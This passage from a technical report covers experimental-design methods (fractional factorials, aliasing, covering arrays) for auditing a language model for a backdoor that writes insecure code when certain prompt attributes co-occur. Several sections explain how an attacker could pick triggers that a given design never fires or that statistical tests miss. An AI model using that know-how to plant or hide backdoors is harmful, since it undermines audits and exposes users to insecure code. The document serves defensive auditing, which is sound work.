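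A design can also contain every combination for some sets of factors larger than its guaranteed order. Box and Meyer note that the eight-factor design does so for 56 of the 70 possible sets of four factors. Box and Hunter mention a 32-run design for sixteen factors that contains every combination of any three. Each three-attribute trigger would fire in four of those 32 runs, although the full grid has 65,536 cells.

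### A trigger that the eight-run design never fires

Suppose the backdoor needs an electricity operator, a foreign language and *no* mention of production use. In the eight-run design, D = AB, so D is + whenever A and B are both +, and the required combination never occurs. All eight runs therefore come out at 20%, however often the auditor repeats them. The sixteen-run design contains the required combination in runs 4 and 8.

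The auditor can list such gaps before sending any prompts. The eight-run design misses eight of the 80 triggers of order three: the four combinations of A, B and D whose signs multiply to minus, and the four combinations of A, C and E with the same product.

Changing a generator's sign changes which triggers the design misses. With D = −AB, the design fires the trigger that requires production not to be mentioned, but no longer fires the one that requires all three attributes to be present. The two generators have four possible combinations of signs, and the four resulting designs together make up the full grid. If the most likely triggers require attributes to be present, the signs in the table are a good choice because they give a design that includes the prompt with all five attributes.

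An attacker who knew the generators and their signs could pick a trigger that the eight runs never fire. If the auditor chose the signs at random, any trigger built from A, B and D would have an even chance of firing. The auditor could also add eight more runs with every sign reversed. Only BCDE would then remain in the defining relation, so the combined sixteen runs would have resolution IV and fire every trigger of order three. Starting with the sixteen-run design instead would also cover order four.

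The auditor could also choose whole cells at random. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, study experiments that assign treatments to units at random. They prove that giving each treatment with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to any chosen order. In a small audit, however, random choice is a poor way to make sure that a trigger fires. Eight random cells miss a given order-two trigger with probability (3/4)^8, or 10%, and a given order-three trigger with probability (7/8)^8, or 34%. The eight-run design fires every order-two trigger and misses only a tenth of order-three triggers.

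### Factors with more than two levels

Generators also work for three-level factors, with remainders after division by three in place of signs. Beder and Diestelkamp (2015), in *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs*, number the levels 0, 1 and 2 and keep the cells in which x + 2y + 2z leaves a remainder of 1. Only nine of the 27 cells qualify:

002, 011, 020, 100, 112, 121, 201, 210, 222.

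If the digits stand for sector, language and country, each sector appears once with each language and once with each country, and each language appears once with each country. The design has resolution III and sets off every two-attribute trigger exactly once.

Counting letters can give the wrong resolution when the number of levels is not prime. Beder and Diestelkamp describe a 64-run design for four factors with four levels each, numbered 0 to 3, which keeps the cells where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄ is divisible by four. Its resolution is III, although the rule involves four factors, which suggests IV. Because 2x₄ is always even, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ must be even too, so half of the level combinations of those three factors never occur. A safer check is the design's strength, the largest t for which every combination of levels of any t factors occurs equally often. Beder and Diestelkamp proved that the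 resolution is always one more than the strength, even in designs that are not defined by generators or whose factors have different numbers of levels.

Equal frequency requires many runs when factors have different numbers of levels. Two three-level factors and two two-level factors have 36 cells. For every pair of levels to occur equally often, the number of runs must be divisible by 9, 6 and 4, so the design needs at least 36 runs, as many as testing every cell. A covering array, which only has to contain each pair at least once, needs nine.

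When factors have different numbers of levels, researchers sometimes choose a design from a catalogue, such as Connor and Young's *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments with Factors at Two and Three Levels* (1959), or run the full grid. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2026), a study of bidding algorithms in simulated auctions, Rawat ran half of the 1,024-cell grid for ten two-level factors, but all 384 cells of the grid for seven two-level factors and one three-level factor.

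### Assumptions that an attacker can break

A design fires a trigger if one of its runs contains the right combination of levels, which requires no assumption about how the model behaves. Interpreting the results does require an assumption, because the analyst can estimate only an average and fifteen separate effects from sixteen runs, while the full grid has 31 effects. The analyst therefore has to assume that many of them are negligible.

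Box and Hunter argue that interactions of three or more factors tend to be small because the response to a continuous variable usually changes smoothly and two solvents are usually alike in some respects. A backdoor need not be smooth, because an attacker chose where it appears.

Later statisticians divided this justification into several principles. Box and Meyer define effect sparsity as the assumption that only a small proportion of effects are active. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) adds effect hierarchy, the assumption that main effects and other low-order effects matter more than high-order interactions. Effect heredity assumes that an interaction is unlikely to be active unless its factors have main effects. The strict version requires every factor in the interaction to have a main effect, while the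 weak version requires only one.

An attacker can break effect sparsity by adding attributes to the trigger. A conjunctive trigger with five attributes makes all 31 of their main effects and interactions non-zero. Effect hierarchy fails for any conjunctive trigger with more than one attribute, because the highest-order interaction is as large as each main effect. Such a trigger still satisfies the strict version of heredity, since all its factors have main effects. An exclusive-or trigger violates both the strict and weak versions because it has no main effects.

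Box and Meyer also describe factor sparsity, which suits auditing better. It assumes that only a few factors, say d, matter, but allows any interactions among them. A conjunctive trigger of order d fits this assumption exactly, and a design of resolution d + 1 is enough to fire it. The auditor still has to guess the largest plausible d, and an attacker can exceed that guess. However, each attribute the attacker adds makes the backdoor fire on fewer of the intended victims' requests.

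### A sixteen-run study of language-model ingredients

Language-model developers face a similar problem when they combine published improvements, which may not work as well together as they do separately. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model using the same sixteen-run, resolution V structure as the example. Each change was a switch, on or off:

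- G: a gate on the output of the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text
- M: the Muon training algorithm
- S: extra normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network
- E: mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token
- H: a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a different kind of memory

The design includes only the sixteen configurations that satisfy I = GMSEH. Sengupta trained each one twice, with different random seeds, and measured the loss, or prediction error, on new text. The experts reduced the loss most, by an average of 0.098, followed by Muon (0.051), the hybrid (0.037) and normalisation (0.019), while the gate made almost no difference.

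Testing one change at a time would have made the gate look useful. When Sengupta added only the gate to the unmodified model, which is not among the sixteen runs, the loss fell by 0.019. That benefit disappeared when averaged over the design, so it apparently depends on the other switches.

The results also violated effect sparsity, even though no attacker was involved. Four of the five main effects and six of the ten two-factor interactions were larger than Sengupta's margin for random variation, so ten of the fifteen effects appeared to be active. Three of those six interactions involved the gate even though it had no clear main effect, which contradicts the strict version of heredity. This reading assumes that the three-factor interactions are small, because the design cannot separate them from the two-factor ones.

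Before repeating the runs, Sengupta estimated the noise with Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are inactive and treats the typical effect size as random variation. Because the effects were not sparse, this estimate was about six times too large, and only three of the fifteen effects stood out. The repeated runs measured the noise directly and revealed the others.

Lenth's method could miss a backdoor completely. Suppose the trigger in the sixteen-run audit needs A, B, C and D, and the measured rates are exact. Only run 16 activates the backdoor, so its rate of insecure code is 60%, against 20% in the other runs, and all fifteen effects equal 5 points. Lenth's method would still estimate the noise at 1.5 times the median effect, or 7.5 points, so none of the effects would look significant. An auditor should therefore look at the rate in each run as well as the effects, and estimate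 the noise from repeated outputs to the same prompt.

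## Aliasing and what it prevents an auditor from concluding

The eight-run design triggers the example's backdoor in runs 4 and 8, so the auditor can see that something is wrong, but identifying the responsible attributes is harder. The design sets D to the product of A and B, so the column for production use is identical to the column for the interaction between sector and language. No calculation on these eight rates can separate the two effects.

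Statisticians call such effects aliased, or confounded. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes confounding as losing the ability to estimate some effects. The defining relation determines every alias, so an auditor can list them all before sending any prompts.

### The alias table of the eight-run design

To find the aliases of an effect, multiply it by each word in the defining relation, I = ABD = ACE = BCDE, and cancel any letter that appears twice. For A, this gives A × ABD = BD, A × ACE = CE and A × BCDE = ABCDE. The main effect of A therefore shares its column with two two-factor interactions and the five-factor interaction. Doing the same for the other columns, and leaving out interactions of three or more factors, gives the alias table:

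| Column | Effects that share it |
|---|---|
| A | A = BD = CE |
| B | B = AD |
| C | C = AE |
| D | D = AB |
| E | E = AC |
| BC | BC = DE |
| BE | BE = CD |

With the higher-order interactions included, each of the seven columns contains four of the 31 effects. The other three effects, ABD, ACE and BCDE, have the same sign in every run, so they only shift the overall average.

In any regular two-level fraction, the estimate from a column equals, on average, the effect of interest plus or minus each of its aliases, with signs that depend on the fraction. Chen (2026) proves this in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, extending a result by Pashley and Bind. The estimate is right only if the aliases are zero or happen to cancel.

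### Five explanations for the same eight rates

In the example, the trigger needs both A and B, and D (mentioning production use) has no effect. But the rate of insecure code averages 40% in the runs with D at + (1, 4, 5 and 8) and 20% in the four with D at −. Mentioning production use therefore appears to add 20 percentage points, exactly as much as the sector or the language. The estimated effects for columns C, E, BC and BE are all zero.

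At least five explanations fit these results exactly. Four involve a conjunctive trigger: A and B; A and D; B and D; or all three together. In the fifth, there is no trigger, and A, B and D each separately add 20 points to a rate that starts at zero.

| Run | A | B | D | A and B | A and D | B and D | A, B and D | Separate influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | + | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
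| 2 | + | − | − | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | − | + | − | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | + | + | + | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | − | − | + | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | + | − | − | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | − | + | − | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | + | + | + | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The design cannot distinguish between the explanations because it omits the combinations of A, B and D for which they predict different results. The product of A, B and D is + in every run, so each run has either exactly one or all three of them at +, never two or none.

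The alias table gives the same result in terms of effects. Each explanation divides the 20 points in a column differently between the main effect and the interaction:

| Explanation | Column A (A + BD) | Column B (B + AD) | Column D (D + AB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 + 0 | 20 + 0 | 0 + 20 |
| A and D | 20 + 0 | 0 + 20 | 20 + 0 |
| B and D | 0 + 20 | 20 + 0 | 20 + 0 |
| A, B and D | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 |
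| Separate influences | 20 + 0 | 20 + 0 | 20 + 0 |

*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) describes the same problem in a four-run experiment on three factors. The contrast for C could reflect a main effect of C, an interaction of A and B, or both.

The explanation that the three attributes act separately is the easiest to challenge. If their effects on the rate of insecure code add up, a prompt with none of the attributes would never produce insecure code in this example, and an auditor who has used the model for ordinary work may know that it sometimes does. In general, the rate with none of the attributes would be p₀ − δ/2, where p₀ is the rate in the low runs and δ is the lift. If δ is more than 2p₀, that rate would be negative, so the auditor can reject this version of the explanation. But the separate effects could still add up on the log-odds scale. Each attribute would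 then multiply the odds of insecure code by about 2.4, and a prompt with none of them would produce it about 9% of the time, which is plausible.

### What the eight runs establish

If the rates are exact, the auditor can conclude that the model writes insecure code more often for some kinds of request than for others, and that the pattern points to sector, language and production use. If the cause is a single conjunctive trigger, it must be one of the four conjunctions that fire in runs 4 and 8 and nowhere else. Each of these needs at least two of A, B and D, and none needs C or E.

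The auditor cannot say that any particular one of the three attributes is needed, since each is missing from one of the four conjunctions. The auditor also cannot say that the attributes interact. Even the list of three depends on the assumption that the rule is simple. A backdoor that fired for foreign-language requests whenever C and E were at the same level would not depend on the sector, but it would also fire in exactly runs 4 and 8.

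These differences matter to whoever acts on the audit. An electricity operator that writes in a foreign language and does not mention production would receive insecure code 60% of the time if the trigger is A and B, 40% if the influences are separate, and 20% under the other three explanations. The statement "This model targets foreign electricity operators" is true in this example, but the eight runs do not support it. A few follow-up runs can distinguish between the explanations.

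Collecting more outputs from the same eight prompts cannot separate aliased effects. Sengupta stressed that repeating the runs of the language-model study did not remove its aliasing. Choosing the generator's sign at random does not help either. With D = −AB, the estimated effect of production use would be −20 points instead of +20. The two estimates average to the true effect of zero, which is what Chen means by calling a randomly chosen fraction unbiased, but the auditor runs only one of the two designs and is wrong by 20 points either way.

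Chen's results also weaken one argument for using a fraction. If the total number of outputs is fixed, a fraction puts more of them in each cell, but on average this does not reduce the estimated uncertainty of an effect. An auditor who can generate 3,200 outputs can take 400 from each of eight cells or 100 from each of 32, with about the same precision. The fraction does save the work of preparing different prompts. When generating and checking programs takes more work than writing prompts, the full grid of 32 cells may be the better choice, because it has no aliases. With ten or fifteen factors, the full grid has too many cells to be practical.

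*A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (Wu, 2017) describes a way to separate some aliased effects without new runs. It replaces a main effect and an interaction with a conditional main effect, which is the effect of one factor at a single level of another. This describes a backdoor well, because a foreign language adds 40 points for an electricity operator and nothing for an unnamed business. In a filtration experiment, the method reduced five significant effects to three, one of which was that the stirring rate mattered only at a low concentration of formaldehyde. However, the method fails for the eight runs here because A and D have the same sign whenever B is at +, so "the effect of A given a foreign language" and "the effect of D given a foreign language" are also aliased.

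### How the sixteen-run design separates them

The sixteen-run design has only one word in its defining relation, I = ABCDE, so each effect has a single alias, made up of all the letters it lacks:

| Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Two-factor interactions (continued) |
|---|---|---|
| A = BCDE | AB = CDE | BD = ACE |
| B = ACDE | AC = BDE | BE = ACD |
| C = ABDE | AD = BCE | CD = ABE |
| D = ABCE | AE = BCD | CE = ABD |
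| E = ABCD | BC = ADE | DE = ABC |

The example's backdoor now produces 20 points in columns A, B and AB and zero in the other twelve. The AB column alone is still ambiguous, because the CDE interaction shares it. But a trigger that needed C, D and E would produce 10 points in each of seven columns (C, D, E, CD, CE, DE and the shared column) and no main effect for A or B. It would also fire in runs 13 and 16 instead of runs 4, 8, 12 and 16. The auditor can therefore tell the two triggers apart from the whole pattern.

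All five explanations that fitted the eight-run data can be told apart here. The conjunction "A and B" fires in four runs, and no other conjunction fires in the same four. An additive effect of D would appear in column D.

This reasoning assumes that the trigger is a conjunction. The sixteen rates would look the same if A and B each added 20 points separately and the rate also rose whenever an odd number of C, D and E were present (an exclusive-or).

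More runs do not guarantee this clarity. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of lecture notes, works through a sixteen-run design for five factors with I = BCDE, in which BC = DE, BD = CE and BE = CD. A trigger that needed B, C and D would fire in the same two runs as one that needed B, C and E, or B, D and E, or C, D and E, or all four factors. The auditor would again have five conjunctions they could not tell apart, even with twice as many runs.

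The better sixteen-run design cannot distinguish among triggers that need four or more attributes. If only run 16 has a raised rate, the trigger could need all five attributes or any four of them, which leaves six possibilities.

### Effects that cancel

Aliasing can make an attribute look like part of the trigger when it isn't, and it can also hide a real interaction. If two effects in the same column have opposite signs, the column shows only the difference between their sizes, which is zero when the sizes are equal.

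Suppose the backdoor still adds 40 points when A and B are both at +, but the model is also more careful with production code, as one might hope. Its normal rate of insecure code is 30% when the prompt does not mention production and 10% when it does. The eight-run design then contains these four combinations, twice each:

| A | B | D = AB | Normal rate | Added by trigger | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
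| − | − | + | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| + | − | − | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| − | + | − | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| + | + | + | 10% | 40 points | 50% |

The measured rates are exactly 10% plus 20 points for each of A and B that is present. The estimated effect for column D is zero because the −20 points from production use cancel the +20 points from the AB interaction. The auditor would report two separate weaknesses, one for electricity operators and one for foreign languages, and would see no sign of a conjunction or of the model's extra care with production code.

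Sengupta similarly warns that in the language-model study, a small result in one column could come from two large contributions with opposite signs. A higher-resolution design makes this less likely because it puts main effects and two-factor interactions in different columns. In the sixteen-run design, the estimates for the same model would be +20 points for A, B and AB and −20 for D.

### Combinations that never occur

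Cancellation also explains why the eight-run design never fires the trigger that needs an electricity operator, a foreign language and no mention of production. In the full grid, the trigger's effects would be 10 points each, with signs given by the product of the required levels: +10 for A, B and AB, and −10 for D, AD, BD and ABD. In the eight runs, column A estimates A + BD, column B estimates B + AD, and column D estimates D + AB, and all three sums are zero.

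An auditor can't detect the backdoor from the average either. The average would be 25% over the full grid, but the ABD effect lowers it to 20% in these eight runs, the same as for a model with no backdoor.

A clean result is evidence only about the triggers that the design's runs would have fired. Even if rates are measured exactly, eight clean runs leave 72 of the 242 possible conjunctive triggers untested. Sixteen clean runs leave 16 untested, all of order five. One of these fires only when A, B, C and D are at + and the task does not touch authentication. Its effects would fall into fifteen aliased pairs, and the two effects in each pair would cancel each other.

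The same caution applies to interpreting an average. In Sengupta's study the attention gate made almost no difference on average, but Sengupta points out that this does not show whether removing the gate from the best configuration would help. That configuration had all five changes switched on, and the design did not include the configuration with the other four changes and no gate.

### Partial aliasing

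In a regular two-level design, two effects either have identical columns (apart from a possible change of sign) or are uncorrelated. Irregular designs also allow partial aliasing, in which two effects are imperfectly correlated. The best-known examples are Plackett–Burman designs. Chang and Li (2026) state in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* that these designs can test up to N − 1 two-level factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. They are regular fractions when N is a power of two, but at other sizes, such as 12 or 20, their effects may be partially aliased.

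Assigning the example's five factors to the first five columns of the twelve-run design gives this table:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | Expected insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | 60% |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | 20% |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | 20% |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | 20% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | 20% |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | 20% |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | 20% |
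| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | 60% |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | 60% |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | 20% |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | 20% |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | 20% |

A and B again have main effects of 20 points, but the AB interaction no longer affects column D alone. *MOODE* (2024), a paper on design software, states that in this design every two-factor interaction adds plus or minus a third of its value to the main effect of each factor outside it. In this table all three signs are negative, so columns C, D and E each show −20/3, or about −6.7 points, although none of these factors has any effect. An auditor who looked only at main effects might conclude that naming a country makes the code slightly safer.

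An auditor can still identify the trigger from the runs in which it fires. The conjunction of A and B fires in runs 1, 8 and 9, and no other conjunction fires in exactly those runs. A and D would fire in runs 1, 3 and 11, B and D in runs 1, 4 and 10, and all three together only in run 1. Twelve runs, four more than the regular eight-run design, are enough to separate all five explanations.

If the rates are exact and there is a single conjunctive trigger, one can count how many of the 242 possible triggers each design would identify:

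| Design | Trigger identified exactly | Trigger fires but shares its pattern with others | Trigger never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 runs, resolution III | 26 | 144 | 72 |
| 12 runs, Plackett–Burman | 70 | 127 | 45 |
| 16 runs, resolution V | 130 | 96 | 16 |
| Full grid of 32 | 242 | 0 | 0 |

The sixteen-run design identifies every trigger of up to three attributes. The Plackett–Burman design identifies every trigger of up to two attributes and fires every three-attribute trigger.

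Partial aliasing becomes much harder to untangle when results are noisy and there are more factors. Wu notes that in a twelve-run design with all eleven columns in use, each main effect has 45 partial aliases, and the number of models that combine the main effects with some of these interactions can approach a million. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes this complexity as the trade-off for using so few runs. For decades, analysts mostly estimated main effects and ignored interactions.

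Wu gives an example from an experiment on the fatigue life of metal castings. The experimenters tested seven factors in twelve runs and analysed only the main effects. Factors F and D appeared to matter, but the effect of D, a heat treatment, had the opposite sign to the one they expected. They suspected an interaction between D and E but thought they could not tell from this design whether there was one. Wu and Hamada later searched for models that included interactions, and found that F and the FG interaction explained 90% of the variation, compared with 45% for F alone.

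The published results show why the heat treatment (D) looked important. The FG interaction is −0.92 on the log lifetime scale, and a third of it, −0.31, is added to the estimate for D, accounting for more than half of D's apparent effect of −0.52. The reanalysis succeeded partly because F had a large main effect, which made an interaction involving F more believable. The same kind of search suits conjunctive triggers but would work poorly for an exclusive-or trigger.

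Partial aliasing can also arise by accident. Pashley and Bind discuss a full grid of three factors in which one cell has no data, as might happen if a model refused to answer one kind of prompt. Suppose the missing cell has A and B at + and C at −. The auditor then knows the effect of A for only three of the four combinations of B and C. In the example, those effects are 0, 0 and 40 points, so their average is 13.3 instead of the true 20. The missing prompt would have fired the backdoor, and a refusal is not evidence that the model is safe there.

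Larger AI experiments often lose more than one cell. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations but completed only 167 because of rate limits and database problems. It reports that no three-factor interaction had a correlation above 0.30 with any two-factor interaction, and it lists its departures from the registered plan. Auditors could usefully report both, but they would need to calculate the correlations from the runs they completed, since dropping runs can create aliases absent from the original plan.

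### Declaring the aliases in advance

Researchers handled aliasing openly in a medical trial called ENACT. The trial, reported in *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features of audit* (Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues, 2022), tested six changes to the reports that tell British health staff how well their service meets clinical standards. The changes included adding a graph, recommending specific actions and quoting a patient. After reading one version of a report, each participant rated how strongly they intended to follow the standard, on a scale from −3 to +3.

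Testing every combination would have required 64 versions of the report for each of five national programmes. The researchers chose half of them with the generator F = ABCDE, which gives I = ABCDEF and resolution VI. Each main effect was aliased with a five-factor interaction, each two-factor interaction with a four-factor one, and the three-factor interactions with one another in ten pairs. The researchers said they would treat interactions of four or more factors as negligible and attribute any effect to the simpler alias. They rejected a quarter fraction because the extra aliasing would have made the two-factor interactions hard to interpret.

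This rule could not be used to choose between two three-factor interactions that were aliased with each other. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* notes that the main analysis included half of the three-factor interactions, chosen in advance. Wright-Hughes and colleagues labelled each result with both names, such as "A * B * E = C * D * F", and declined to interpret it. They also used one pair, ABF = CDE, to divide the 32 versions into two balanced blocks for randomisation, which gave up a comparison they could not have interpreted anyway.

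The trial randomised 1,241 entries, but some people had completed it repeatedly to collect £25 vouchers. The researchers excluded everyone from the five days affected, which left 638 participants. None of the six changes had a clear main effect on intention. The graph and the optional extra detail did interact (coefficient −0.112, p = 0.047), with intention higher for either one alone than for both or neither. The researchers acknowledged that aliasing could explain all or part of any significant effect, but thought this unlikely because high-order interactions are usually small.

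That assumption is reasonable for graphs and quotations in a report, but it would mislead an auditor looking for a backdoor. If a trigger needed A, B, C and D, an auditor who followed ENACT's rule would attribute the ABCD interaction to its simpler alias, EF. Equal main effects for A, B, C and D, with none for E or F, would be evidence of the mistake. An auditor can publish the alias table beforehand, as ENACT did, but should also list the conjunctive triggers that would produce each possible pattern of results.

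## Covering arrays and their record against hardware Trojans

A fractional factorial contains every combination of a few levels equally often, which helps an auditor estimate effects. To set off a backdoor, the auditor only needs each combination to occur at least once. Covering arrays meet this weaker requirement with fewer runs, especially when there are many factors. Software testers developed them in the 1990s, and hardware researchers have since tried them on circuits with planted malicious logic.

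### A six-run array for the five attributes

In a covering array of strength t, every combination of levels of any t factors occurs in at least one run. Such an array therefore sets off every conjunctive trigger of order t or lower that its factors and levels can express. *New Covering Array Numbers* (Izquierdo-Marquez and Torres-Jimenez, 2017) uses the standard notation CA(N; t, k, v) for an array of strength t with N runs and k factors of v levels each, although elsewhere in this report k is the order of a trigger.

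Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give a six-run array of strength 2 for five two-level factors. With the example's attributes as its columns, it looks like this:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | Expected insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | 60% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 20% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | − | 20% |
| 4 | − | − | + | − | + | 20% |
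| 5 | − | − | − | + | + | 20% |
| 6 | + | + | + | + | − | 60% |

The backdoor fires in runs 1 and 6. Every other trigger defined by the presence or absence of two of these attributes also fires at least once. Serra and colleagues prove that an array covers all pairs if every column has as many + as − signs and no two columns are identical or exact opposites. For example, if A at + never occurred with B at −, B would be + wherever A is +, and the two columns would be identical because each has three plus signs.

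A strength-2 array for five factors needs at least six runs, because five runs can cover the pairs of at most four factors. For the same five factors, the formulas that Izquierdo-Marquez and Torres-Jimenez list give a minimum of ten runs at strength 3 and sixteen at strength 4.

An auditor can build the ten-run array from the two one-at-a-time sweeps described earlier, one starting from the neutral prompt and the other from the prompt with all five attributes. Removing the two starting prompts leaves five runs with only one attribute present and five with only one absent. A trigger of order three requires either at most one of its three attributes to be present or at most one to be absent, so at least one of the ten runs fires it.

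| Design | Runs | Highest order always fired | Triggers fired, out of 242 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array, strength 2 | 6 | 2 | 139 |
| Fractional factorial, resolution III | 8 | 2 | 170 |
| Covering array, strength 3 | 10 | 3 | 190 |
| Fractional factorial, resolution V | 16 | 4 | 226 |
| Full grid | 32 | 5 | 242 |

The sixteen-run fractional factorial is itself a covering array of strength 4, and no smaller one exists. With only five factors, then, a covering array saves a few runs at best, but the saving is larger with more factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, by Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, gives a 13-run array that covers every triple of ten on-off settings, while a regular fractional factorial of the same strength needs 32 runs.

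### What the smaller array gives up

In the six-run array, some pairs of levels occur twice and others once, so the columns are correlated. If the auditor calculates main effects in the usual way, the estimates for sector and language are each 26.7 percentage points instead of 20. The estimates for naming a country and mentioning production use are also 26.7 points, although neither has any effect, and only the estimate for authentication is correctly zero.

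Knowing which runs fired does not identify the trigger either. Runs 1 and 6 have all of A, B, C and D at +, and each of the other runs has only one of them at +. Any trigger that needs two or more of those four attributes therefore fires only in runs 1 and 6. There are eleven such triggers, compared with four conjunctions that fitted the eight-run results. The auditor needs more runs, or a locating array, to choose among the eleven.

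A covering array also has little redundancy. A trigger that needs an electricity operator and a login task fires only in run 1, so all the evidence for it comes from one cell. If the model refuses the prompt in run 2, four pairs of levels go untested, including an electricity operator writing in English. The auditor should then find another run that contains those pairs.

### Why the number of runs grows so slowly

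For pairs of two-level factors, the minimum number of runs is known exactly. The largest number of factors that N runs can cover is the number of ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1.

| Runs | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most two-level factors | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 56 | 126 | 210 |

Each factor in a covering array of strength 2 needs its own column of signs, with one sign per run. Adding two runs lengthens the columns and allows three to four times as many factors. By contrast, a design that estimates each main effect separately needs more runs than factors. For 128 factors, a Plackett–Burman design takes 132 runs and a covering array of strength 2 takes 11.

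A calculation with random runs shows why growth is slow at higher strengths too. One random run contains a particular combination of t levels with probability 1/v^t, so N random runs all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. Let M be the number of combinations to cover, which is v^t times the number of ways to choose t factors from k. On average, the runs miss M × (1 − 1/v^t)^N combinations. If this average is below one, at least one set of N runs must miss none of them, so a covering array of that size exists. Solving for N gives roughly

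N ≈ v^t × ln(M).

The logarithm of M grows no faster than t × ln(k) as factors are added. Doubling the number of factors therefore adds only a limited number of runs, while raising the strength by one multiplies the number of runs by at least v.

Kuhn, Simos and Kacker give a realistic example with nine settings of an Android phone, each with three to five values. The full grid has 172,800 configurations.

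| Strength | Runs | Share of the full grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

For rough planning, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, take v^t runs as the best case and expect the real number to be up to two or three times that. By this rule, the audit with ten factors of four levels each would need at most about 50 runs for pairs and 200 for triples, compared with more than a million for the full grid.

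When factors have different numbers of levels, those with the most levels set the minimum number of runs. Twelve sectors and eight languages make 96 pairs, so any array of strength 2 that includes both factors has at least 96 runs. A few two-level factors can vary within those runs without adding more. An auditor can therefore shrink the test more by cutting sectors or languages than by dropping yes-or-no attributes.

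### Building an array

Finding the smallest array is usually very hard, so testers use algorithms that quickly find a reasonably small one. A greedy algorithm adds one run at a time, always picking a run that covers as many new combinations as possible.

*IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, adds one factor at a time instead. It starts with every combination of levels of the first t factors. For each new factor, it first gives every existing run a level of that factor, choosing the level that covers the most new combinations (horizontal growth). It then adds runs for any combinations still missing (vertical growth).

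NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* works through a small case with two levels each of A and B and three levels of C. The full grid of A and B gives four runs:

| Run | A | B | C | How the run arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 | starting grid, then C added |
| 2 | A1 | B2 | C2 | starting grid, then C added |
| 3 | A2 | B1 | C3 | starting grid, then C added |
| 4 | A2 | B2 | C1 | starting grid, then C added |
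| 5 | A2 | B1 | C2 | vertical growth |
| 6 | A1 | B2 | C3 | vertical growth |

After horizontal growth, the first four runs still lack four pairs: A1 with C3, A2 with C2, B1 with C2, and B2 with C3. Two more runs cover these pairs, two in each run. The order in which the algorithm covers missing combinations can affect the size of the final array. *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) describes an order that reduced the number of tests for many real systems.

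These algorithms are fast enough for most audits. NIST's free ACTS tool uses this approach, and Kuhn, Simos and Kacker ran it on a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with twelve inputs and 460,800 possible combinations. It covered all pairs in 100 runs, which is the minimum because two of the inputs have ten values each. For strength 6, it produced 10,941 runs in about a minute.

### Combinations that cannot occur

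Some cells make no sense as prompts. If one factor is whether the conversation has a system prompt and another is its language, no prompt can combine "no system prompt" with "system prompt in French". Testers call the rules that exclude such combinations constraints. An auditor cannot simply delete the impossible runs from a finished array, because each may also contain the only occurrence of a valid pair.

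The array therefore has to account for the constraints from the start. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, illustrate this with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. A rule that a certain browser on Linux cannot use the local network removes two of the 36 combinations. Nine runs cover every pair of values that occurs in the remaining 34. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, the IPOG algorithm accepts constraints.

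Constraints can raise or lower the minimum number of runs. In an example from Serra and colleagues with five two-level factors, the minimum is six runs when one pair of levels is forbidden, five when a second is added, and six again when a third is added. A forbidden pair no longer needs covering, which can save a run, but forbidding it also limits which levels can share a run. Constraints also make it NP-hard to decide whether a pairwise array of a given size exists, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

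The harder part for an auditor is deciding which combinations are impossible. A bakery's request for software to control a power substation is odd, but a model will answer it, and an attacker may prefer an odd combination because ordinary tests are unlikely to include it. The auditor should forbid only combinations that nobody could write as a prompt.

### Choosing the strength

Most advice on strength comes from studies of ordinary software faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies. They counted how many conditions had to hold together to cause each failure, which is the same as the order of a trigger.

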